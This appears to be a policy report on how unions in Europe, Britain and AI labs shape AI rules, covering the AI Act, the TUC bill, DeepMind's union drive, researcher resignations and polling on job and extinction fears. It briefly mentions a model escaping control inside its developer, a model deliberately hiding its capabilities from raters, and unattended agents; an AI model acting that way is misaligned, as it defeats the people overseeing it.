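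Delay could still be useful if people used the time well. An industry that adopts AI ten years late can learn from the accidents of earlier adopters, and legislators have longer to write rules before the technology becomes hard to remove. Delay helps mainly with risks from how people use AI, and does little about a model that escapes control inside the company that built it.

A longshore-style settlement could even work against safety campaigners, because the employers were paying for an end to obstruction. If unions accepted a share of AI profits on the same terms, they would lose money whenever they delayed a new system. Employers probably asked for the promise about health and safety because they suspected that dockworkers sometimes used safety as a pretext. AI companies could easily suspect the same of a union that talks about catastrophe while it negotiates over jobs.

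## What have British and European unions obtained through legislation?

Workers who don't control a bottleneck need laws that bind every employer in a market. Unions in the European Union have won several such laws on AI and are pressing for another. British unions have had a draft bill since 2024, but no government has taken it up. Their clearest recent gain came from threatening industrial action.

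### Rights over new technology in Germany and Brussels

Germany's works councils, which staff can elect in any private workplace with at least five employees, give employees a say in new technology even if they don't belong to a union. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor how employees behave or perform. Labor courts interpret this broadly, so it covers most software that records who did what. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. An American union facing the same software might first have to argue that it was a mandatory subject of bargaining. Since 2021, German councils have also been able to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense without first proving that they need one.

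The council's veto covers monitoring but not job losses. If an insurer replaces its claims clerks with software, the council can usually force it to pay compensation but can't block the layoffs. In January 2024 a Hamburg court also refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they typed and so wasn't monitoring them.

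Councils don't seem to make AI less useful to employers. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers improved their jobs and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms is a tiny sample, but the result fits the earlier research on German worker representation.

About half of German employees work under a collective agreement. Industry-wide agreements could in principle stop competitors from undercutting an insurer that keeps its clerks rather than replacing them with AI. At the European level, unions and employers have mostly signed general commitments on AI. Under their 2020 framework agreement on digitalization, humans should stay in control of AI, but the agreement leaves implementation to national unions and employers and sets no penalties.

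Unions also have a formal role in making EU law. The European Commission, which proposes nearly all EU laws, must consult unions and employers twice before proposing one on working conditions. Union leaders meet the heads of the EU institutions at a summit twice a year, most recently in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Main messages from the Tripartite Social Summit of 14 October 2026* (2026).

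The duty to consult does not cover most other kinds of law. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the single market, so the Commission did not have to consult unions on it in this way, and probably would not have to for a new law on frontier models. European unions therefore have more influence over workplace AI rules than over catastrophic-risk measures, which gives them a practical reason to concentrate on the workplace.

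### The TUC's draft bill

The TUC published its *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* in April 2024. Two barristers, Allen and Masters, wrote the 13-part bill with advice from a committee that included unions, the technology industry's trade body and MPs from several parties. A Commons motion had sought a bill on the same subject a year earlier, without success (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)*, 2023).

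| Part | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Define the terms, including "high-risk" decisions, which have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker or jobseeker |
| 3 | Make employers assess the risks before using AI for such decisions and every 12 months after, consult staff, keep a register of systems, explain decisions and let a person reconsider them |
| 4 | Ban emotion recognition in high-risk decisions where it could harm workers |
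| 5 | Make employers prove that a system doesn't discriminate, with a defense for those that bought it from someone else and audited it properly |
| 6 | Create a right to disconnect from work |
| 7 | Make it automatically unfair to dismiss someone by relying unfairly on AI |
| 8 | Give unions the data that employers hold on their members, and consultation at least a month before high-risk use |
| 9 | Set standards for the audits in Part 5 |
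| 10 | Give regulators duties and principles to apply |
| 11 | Make employers follow employment tribunals' recommendations |
| 12 | Encourage innovation |
| 13 | Let ministers ease the rules for very small businesses |

The bill is broader than California's new law on automated firing, since it also covers hiring and gives unions a role. But its main duties apply only when an employer uses AI to make or support a decision about a person. If a bank's directors decided, without using AI, to replace 500 clerks with a chatbot, the bill would add little to the consultation that British law already requires before mass redundancies. It would add more if the bank then used software to choose which clerks to dismiss.

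One provision could indirectly affect developers. It would require an employer's risk assessment to describe, where practicable, how the system was built, including its training data and testing. Employers would presumably ask their suppliers for this information, and a supplier that refused might lose sales. But the provision is meant to protect workers' legal rights, not to find dangerous capabilities.

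Labour won the general election three months after the TUC published the bill. Many of the TUC's member unions help fund the party, so this looked like a good opportunity. The new government's main labor law, the Employment Rights Act 2025, strengthened unions in other ways but left out the TUC's AI provisions. The TUC doesn't seem to have got the bill introduced in Parliament since.

### Equity's vote on digital scanning

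Equity, the British performers' union, turned to employers instead, renegotiating its film and television agreements with Pact, the producers' trade body. In December 2025, during those talks, it asked members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set. Screen Daily reported that turnout was 75 percent of the roughly 7,700 eligible members, and that 99 percent of those who voted said they would refuse.

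The ballot was only indicative, so it gave members no legal protection if they refused to be scanned. Equity said it would hold a formal ballot on industrial action if Pact still rejected AI protections, according to IBC. Refusing a scan is a clever form of action because a performer gives up much less than in a strike. It also directly hinders the use of the technology, since a producer can't easily make a good digital replica without the performer's help.

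Pact took almost a year to agree. The Canary (2026) reported that in June 2026 its agreement with Equity still contained no AI protections, nearly three years after American actors had won their first. In November Equity announced a deal containing what it called the first collective AI protections in British film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*. The three-year offer included rules on digital replicas and higher pay. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reported that minimum fees would rise by 24.1 percent on films with budgets above £50 million. Equity recommended that members accept the offer, and they had until November 30 to vote.

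If they accepted, Equity will have won more on AI from a nonbinding ballot than the TUC has from two years of lobbying for its bill. Few other British unions could use the same tactic, because most of their members, such as insurance clerks, are not asked to be scanned and so cannot refuse.

### What the AI Act gives workers

Unions particularly use three provisions of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. It also classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to hire, promote, fire, monitor or evaluate people, or to assign tasks based on people's behavior or traits. Developers of these systems must manage the risks and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Finally, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

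Only the emotion recognition ban is in force. It began in February 2025 and applies to systems that infer feelings from physical signals, such as a person's face or voice. A call center can't use software to detect anger in its agents' voices, but the ban doesn't cover software that judges their mood from written messages. The rules on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* notes, but the EU has postponed them. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for employment systems. The duty to notify workers is part of the same package, so it is delayed too.

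Notice gives workers no right to refuse a system. It is most useful where national law lets them act on the information, as in Germany. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the main federation of European unions, complained that the Act lacked workplace-specific protections. IndustriAll Europe, which represents manufacturing workers, quotes the ETUC's deputy general secretary, Isabelle Schömann, as calling the Act "an important first step" that did little about the rapid spread of AI at work.

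### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive goes much further, but only for people who get their work through apps such as Uber. EU member countries had to write the directive into their own laws by December 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's two main parts as a presumption of employment and the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency.

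The presumption means that if the facts suggest a platform controls how someone works, the platform has to prove that the person is really self-employed. This can decide whether a courier gets sick pay and a minimum wage. EU governments fought over the test for control and left it to national law, so couriers may find it much easier to claim employee status in one country than in another.

The rules on algorithms apply to self-employed people as well. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotions or private conversations, or collect data about workers when they aren't working. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can demand an explanation, and platforms must consult employees' representatives before changing their automated systems. On larger platforms, these representatives can hire an expert at the platform's expense.

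Spain's 2021 law on delivery riders offers some early evidence on the employment rules. Deliveroo left the country. Glovo kept using self-employed riders despite heavy penalties and announced only in December 2024 that it would employ them. A presumption of employment can therefore change how a large company operates, but the company may be able to resist it for years.

### The campaign for a wider directive

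The ETUC has wanted similar rules for all workers since 2022. In a 2025 resolution, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, its executive committee asked for a directive that would let workers challenge and overturn AI decisions and require employers to involve unions in decisions about AI.

The European Parliament can't propose such a law itself, but it can ask the Commission to. On December 17, 2025, it voted for new rules by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to its *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands protections against algorithmic management at work* reported that members wanted employers to consult workers about systems that affect pay, evaluation or working hours, and to stop processing data about workers' emotions.

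The Parliament's request passed by a large majority, but it included a concession. The center-right European People's Party, the Parliament's biggest group, removed the word "legislative", so the Parliament asked only for a "proposal", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*. A proposal could be voluntary guidance. The Commission had three months to respond, and its reply in March 2026 committed it to little, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*.

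Unions now hope for binding rules in the Quality Jobs Act, a broader proposal on working conditions. Aloisi and De Stefano report that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, wanted the Commission to adopt the proposal in early December with a chapter on algorithmic management. Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on a text, which often takes years. Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Finnish unions' Brussels office, told Demokraatti she feared the political climate would weaken the act (*Pomoni on algoritmi*, 2026).

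AI also competes with other demands for unions' attention. Eight hundred workers from construction, transport, food and hospitality rallied outside the Commission on December 1 to call for a strong Quality Jobs Act. According to the EFBWW, the building workers' federation, they wanted limits on subcontracting, regulation of labor agencies and stronger inspections.

### The dispute over simpler rules

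The EU has been cutting some rules while unions ask for more. In May 2026 lawmakers agreed on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which simplifies the AI Act and removes machinery from its direct scope, including AI components that keep machines safe. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, make the ETUC's case against this change with the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer would have had specific duties on matters such as data quality and cybersecurity. The Commission now has until August 2028 to write equivalent duties into the EU's separate machinery law.

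Manufacturers had lobbied for the change, arguing that two overlapping laws meant duplicate paperwork. Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already had ways to avoid that. They probably overstate the gap a little, since the new machinery law, which applies from January 2027, already requires outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning. But their worry about a two-year wait is reasonable. It also shows European unions defending rules about whether AI systems work safely around the people near them, which is closer to the safety movement's concerns than most of labor's agenda.

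### Whether the rules change anything

Algorithmic management is already common in Europe. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) cites a survey by Eurofound, an EU research agency, in which 19 percent of workers said software monitored their performance and 18 percent said it assigned their tasks. Workers under such systems reported more time pressure and stress, but the software may not be the cause, since employers may monitor jobs that were already stressful.

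Most enforcement so far has relied on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which predates all of these measures. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled for drivers whom Uber had dismissed by algorithm. A British drivers' union supported their case. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. In December 2023 French regulators fined Amazon's warehouse business €32 million for monitoring workers too closely, and Amazon challenged the fine in court.

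These cases show that courts will sometimes examine whether a human reviewer did any real work, but the cases took years and depended on determined complainants. Data protection law also has a basic limit, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, because an employer can handle its workers' data legally and still use it to set unreasonable targets. It is mostly unknown whether the newer laws do better, because the high-risk rules haven't taken effect and the platform deadline has only just passed.

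Nearly all of the European rules regulate how employers use software to manage people who still have jobs. None of this evidence suggests that the rules have reduced the number of jobs employers automate.

### What European unions say about frontier models

The AI Act also contains catastrophic-risk measures that are stricter in some ways than those in California's SB 53. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

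Unions seem to have left the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and systemic risk to others. The ETUC's 2025 resolution covers liability, copyright, energy use, monopolies and the treatment of people who label training data, but does not mention either subject. The confederation does have technical expertise, and *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, from CEN-CENELEC, describes how it helped write two official standards under the Act, on risk management and quality management. Both standards are for high-risk systems such as hiring software.

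Some of the ETUC's positions would fit badly with a slowdown. It wants Europe to "assert its leadership in ethical AI development" and spend public money on European AI infrastructure. But it also asks for worker influence at the research and development stage. A safety campaigner could build on that demand, although the resolution ties it to job quality and productivity.

UNI Global Union, which represents service workers worldwide, published ten principles for ethical AI in 2017. They include a ban on an AI arms race, by which the union meant autonomous weapons. Its European branch now campaigns for workers to be informed and consulted at work. Neither organization appears to have taken a position on systemic-risk models.

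Britain has no frontier AI law for unions to support. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to decide which risks its rules should address. On December 7, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said no country could pass such a law alone and that trying might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

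The TUC does not appear to have campaigned on the delayed legislation, although some staff at Google DeepMind in London have been organizing. In *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*, its April 2024 statement launching the bill, the federation argued for workplace law by pointing out that OpenAI and Meta were about to release models that could reason and plan. One of its current technology campaigns, *We're calling for an NHS-led alternative to Palantir* (2026), is about who controls health data.

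The Australian Council of Trade Unions, a national federation like the TUC, has cited AI pioneers' fears of losing control of the technology as a reason for an effective regulator. *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (Donnelly, 2026), a September 2026 statement by its new secretary, Melissa Donnelly, called for a licensing regime on behalf of the whole Australian union movement. Australian union members face much the same threats to their jobs as the TUC's do, so the TUC's silence on loss of control looks like a choice of priorities that safety campaigners might be able to change. They could start by asking the TUC to support Sobel's bill.

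## Can workers inside AI companies influence how models are built?

The European directives, the Hollywood contracts and California's new labor laws mostly restrict employers that use AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train it, and their staff could slow frontier AI more directly than any other group of workers. If one of these companies kept a dangerous model in-house, its researchers might be the only people who knew, and they could refuse to work on it.

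Staff at AI companies have forced a major decision within days only once, and they used their power against a board that included critics of the industry's speed. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, without properly explaining why. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the staff were loyal to Altman or angry at the board. They were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company surviving. The episode gives some reason to doubt that a union of AI researchers would favor caution.

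### What Google's staff won and lost

Google's employees have the longest record of protest. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The protesters had changed what Google would develop, a decision that American labor law would not have required the company to bargain over.

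Google quietly removed the promise from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, but Google went ahead.

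Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal from inside. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he says he sent a proposal to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, and nothing more came of it. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. In a post on X quoted by Fortune, he said Google accepted that it "can't veto usage" and agreed to modify its safety filters for the government. The dispute was therefore partly about the model's safeguards as well as its customers.

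Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened their bargaining power since 2018. Google has also become more willing to punish protest. It fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees and contractors founded in January 2021, has not restored that power. It is part of the Communications Workers of America and began with about 230 members. It has not won a vote among Google's staff as a whole, so the company has no duty to bargain with it. Its members can still publicize problems and file labor board charges. When YouTube Music contractors in Austin voted to join in 2023, Google refused to bargain, saying another company employed them, and the contractors lost their jobs the next year. There is no sign that the union has changed how Google trains a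 model.

Job security now seems to concern more of Google's staff than military work does. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported that union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures in July 2026. More than seven times as many people signed it as signed the Pentagon letter, though its organizers may have had longer to collect names.

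### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind or still did. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

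- not to ban or punish criticism over risks
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

OpenAI used to make departing staff choose between promising not to criticize it and risking shares they had already earned. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to promise, although he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, and OpenAI dropped it within days.

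Press coverage had thus led to much of the first demand being met before the letter appeared. SB 53 later gave some California staff a narrower version of the protection that the signatories wanted. The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let employees decide when to reveal confidential information. No leading developer seems to have adopted it in full.

### The union drive at DeepMind in London

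DeepMind's London staff are trying to replace occasional protests with a recognized union, which Nolan says would be the first at a frontier AI lab. In May 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) held a vote among its members at DeepMind, and 98 percent of those who voted backed the bid. The CWU and a second union, Unite, wanted to represent about 1,000 people. They asked Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

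Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the state conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that if such talks fail, unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition.

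*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article from a pro-labor publisher, reports that as of December 1 about 1,200 staff were due to vote soon. To win, the organizers would need only a majority of those voting. They hope that more than half the office takes part, in which case just over 300 votes could be enough.

Winning recognition would not by itself give the workers a say over military contracts. Statutory recognition in Britain covers pay, hours and holidays, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on only those subjects. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management makes the same point, and management appears to be right about what the law can compel. Google could still agree to discuss other subjects if it wanted to keep its researchers.

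The campaign includes what the CWU calls research strikes, in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. British law protects strikes over working conditions and duties but not purely political ones, so a strike for the right to refuse a project would probably be legally safer than one against the Pentagon deal itself.

A right of refusal could matter for catastrophic risk if it were worded broadly enough to let a researcher refuse to help a model train its successor. But if 30 people refused, the company could assign the work to some of the other 1,170, so the right would stop a project only if refusal was widespread or the refusers had rare skills.

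The staff have had more success against a lifetime ban on criticizing the company. After two researchers resigned in October over DeepMind's military work, colleagues checked their own contracts for the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). One of the two was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been part of the union drive. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), she told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the ban. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about it. One said the ban was meant "to basically intimidate people", as quoted in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

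Google removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new hires. An executive said Google did not apply the restriction to former staff, but employees wanted it removed from existing contracts too. By December the company was looking at changing those, according to Steinhorn. This is the London staff's clearest gain so far, and it relates to the first demand of the 2024 letter. Liguori's public defiance probably did more to win it than the unions' formal talks.

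Unions elsewhere can help secure legal rights that DeepMind's researchers could not have won alone, such as a union's right to enter workplaces. In November, after a new law established that right, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

### The resignations of autumn 2026

The best-known departures that autumn were over the risk of human extinction, whereas the London drive was mostly about war. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post that received 104 million views, according to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science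 at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

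These warnings reached people union leaders also want to reach. Senator Warren's call for a pause and Weingarten's column on AI safety both came within two weeks after Coxon's post. The timing doesn't show that the post prompted either, since AI agents' attacks on outside companies were also in the news.

### Leaving or organizing

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to researchers who had trained with him or on his work. Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's models. He admits that he once minimized colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

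One argument for leaving is that a researcher who stays speeds up the race, whatever their intentions. Someone who leaves can also speak more freely and work for an organization with different incentives. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he gives competition as a reason to doubt that any company will invest enough in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much.

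But a company can replace people who leave with people who are less worried. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers take catastrophic risk seriously. If half of them resign and the company replaces them with people who don't, the share who do falls from 20 percent to 10. Those who remain have fewer allies, and a union loses 100 likely supporters. Outside evaluators also need people inside the company who will tell them what to look for.

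Organizing keeps those people in their jobs and lets them act together, which is how they won in 2018. But it is slow. The London unions have spent seven months seeking the right to bargain, while the company has kept developing models. A union must also represent colleagues who want to build faster, so a safety faction could win the recognition vote and then lose arguments about policy.

The case for leaving is stronger for people doing pretraining, because their work directly makes models more capable. Someone who tests models for dangerous behavior has more reason to stay, if the company acts on the results. Leaving and staying can also be complementary, as they were over the DeepMind contracts, when a resignation drew attention to a clause and the remaining staff pressed the company to remove it.

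### Data workers and content moderators

AI companies also depend on data workers, who label examples, rate models' answers and sort through violent or sexual material to train filters to recognize it. Many work for contractors in poorer countries. Time reported in January 2023 that OpenAI's contractor Sama had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of abuse and violence for a safety filter. That May, more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. Other Kenyan workers later started the Data Labelers Association.

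They mainly want better pay, secure contracts, psychological care and freedom from strict secrecy agreements. These are ordinary labor demands, but some directly affect safety. A traumatized worker who has only a few seconds for each item will mislabel more items, and a model trained on those labels will learn the mistakes. Secrecy agreements also stop workers from reporting dangerous outputs that they see before the public does.

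In 2023 Ed Stackhouse, an American rater who checked answers for Google's chatbot through the contractor Appen, warned Congress that raters' deadlines could make the chatbot a "dangerous" product. Appen dismissed him and five other members of the Alphabet Workers Union that June, but soon took them back.

Better conditions for data workers would mostly make filters and ratings more reliable. They would do little about a model that deliberately hides what it can do, because raters judge only the answers they see. Data workers also have little power to press their demands, because contractors can move labeling to another country and developers increasingly use AI models to rate other models' answers.

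### How much leverage researchers have left

Researchers have more leverage than data workers because they are much harder to replace, but their shares give them a reason not to use it. An engineer with $2 million in company stock would lose $500,000 if a pause cut its value by a quarter. A union could weaken this incentive by negotiating for more of their pay in cash, but most members would probably want the cash as well as the shares. Kokotajlo's refusal showed that some people will give up a fortune, though most OpenAI staff in 2023 were not asking to slow down.

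Automation is a newer threat to workers' leverage. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too. If AI agents could carry on 70 percent of a lab's work unattended, even a complete walkout would cut its output by only 30 percent. For now, that loss might still be enough to win concessions, because the lab would fall behind its rivals.

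Such a strike could itself be dangerous if the company kept its agents running with nobody watching them. Hospital unions face a similar problem and often leave emergency cover in place. A union of AI researchers could similarly stop work on new models but keep monitoring the systems already in use.

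## Does fear of job loss raise public support for catastrophic-risk rules?

Most people can't slow an AI company by refusing to work for it, but they can vote. Many more Americans worry about AI's effect on jobs than belong to a union, so safety campaigners would gain a lot if that worry also led people to support limits on frontier AI.

Fear of job loss might raise support for catastrophic-risk rules, because someone who distrusts AI companies over layoffs may find it easier to believe that they are also careless about pathogens. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one fear about AI seldom pushes out another. The opposite prediction is that, because attention is limited, people who fear for their jobs will ask for retraining and severance pay and lose interest once they get them. Leicht expects something like this. Labor skeptics have made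 the reverse complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from harm to workers.

### What people fear and what they want done

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a March survey of 1,397 American adults, found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Only 30 percent of employed respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar Gallup figure for technology in general, at 27 percent of workers.

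Survey answers about job loss depend a lot on wording. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that polls for Democrats, found that 56 percent of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52 percent were concerned about losing one for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first because it includes losses to AI, so mentioning AI seems to make people report more fear.

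Fear of catastrophe is common too. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The poll followed several warnings about rogue agents, so concern may have been unusually high.

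The same people often hold both concerns. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about 80 percent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)), so at least 60 percent gave both answers. If the two concerns were unrelated, the overlap would be about 64 percent. An overlap close to 80 percent would mean that nearly everyone who gave one answer also gave the other. The pollsters could calculate the actual overlap from data they already have. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver, called job loss his main worry about AI and also mentioned the *Terminator* films.

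Even a large overlap between the two fears wouldn't show that one causes the other, and there are some signs that it doesn't. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Yet most Republicans and most Democrats told the Associated Press that protecting workers was important. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's March poll, 81 percent of the youngest adults expected fewer jobs, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers, but the young were no more likely to be very concerned about AI overall.

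In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, which is close to the pause Weingarten wants. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

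Job programs are about as popular as safety standards. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), in *Milken-Harris Poll*, report that 80 percent of Americans want AI workforce programs now. But respondents didn't have to choose between the two, and voters who support both may still care which one Congress passes first.

### What the AFL-CIO's poll measured

In May 2026, the AFL-CIO released research based on focus groups, a poll with David Binder Research, and surveys from the progressive pollster Data for Progress. The federation presumably paid for the research, and used the results to promote its Workers First Initiative. AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that unions were the only institution with positive net trust on AI, at +26. But People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* says the share who trusted unions for accurate information fell short of a majority. Net trust would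 be +26 if, for example, 46 percent trusted unions and 20 percent didn't.

*Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* lists the most popular measures from the Data for Progress work. Eighty-five percent of respondents thought workers should know if AI is monitoring them, 79 percent wanted meaningful human oversight, 78 percent wanted workers to share in the profits from AI, and 72 percent wanted workers to have a say in how employers use it. These measures are easy to agree with because their wording includes no trade-offs.

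The published results don't cover testing frontier models or pausing their development, so they don't show whether people would also trust unions on those subjects.

### Message experiments

Testing whether one fear affects another requires giving people different messages at random and comparing their answers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter. Job loss was one of the immediate harms that most concerned people.

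The table gives the average change that the existential-risk headlines produced, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
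| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures for existential harm and the +0.18 were statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42 points, which would have been evidence of distraction, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Overall, reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction and no less worried about present harms.

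This is good evidence that the labor skeptics' complaint is wrong about ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence about politics, because legislators and funders have limited time and money as well as limited attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result does not show what regulators and funders pay attention to. However, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews evidence on policy and public debate and concludes that attention to AI's current harms has not fallen.

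An alliance with unions depends more on the reverse effect, whether talking about jobs changes what people think about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi have some of the data needed to test this, because one group read only about immediate risks. A chart in their article shows how that group rated existential risks in the third study, but the text doesn't estimate the difference from the control group. Another researcher could calculate it from their public data. It would still be an imperfect test of fear about jobs, because the headlines covered immediate risks in general. The second study also measured support for AI policies, but the main article doesn't report those results.

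In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages might help campaigners get people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which message in each set would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which least likely. The messages covered six themes. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

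The researchers work for a campaign agency and two groups concerned with technology's risks. They conclude that campaigns about everyday worries can create "policy demand" for measures against AI's risks in general. Their test doesn't show this, because ranking messages by the signatures they get can't establish whether someone who signs because of layoffs will then support testing for dangerous capabilities. That person might support a retraining program instead.

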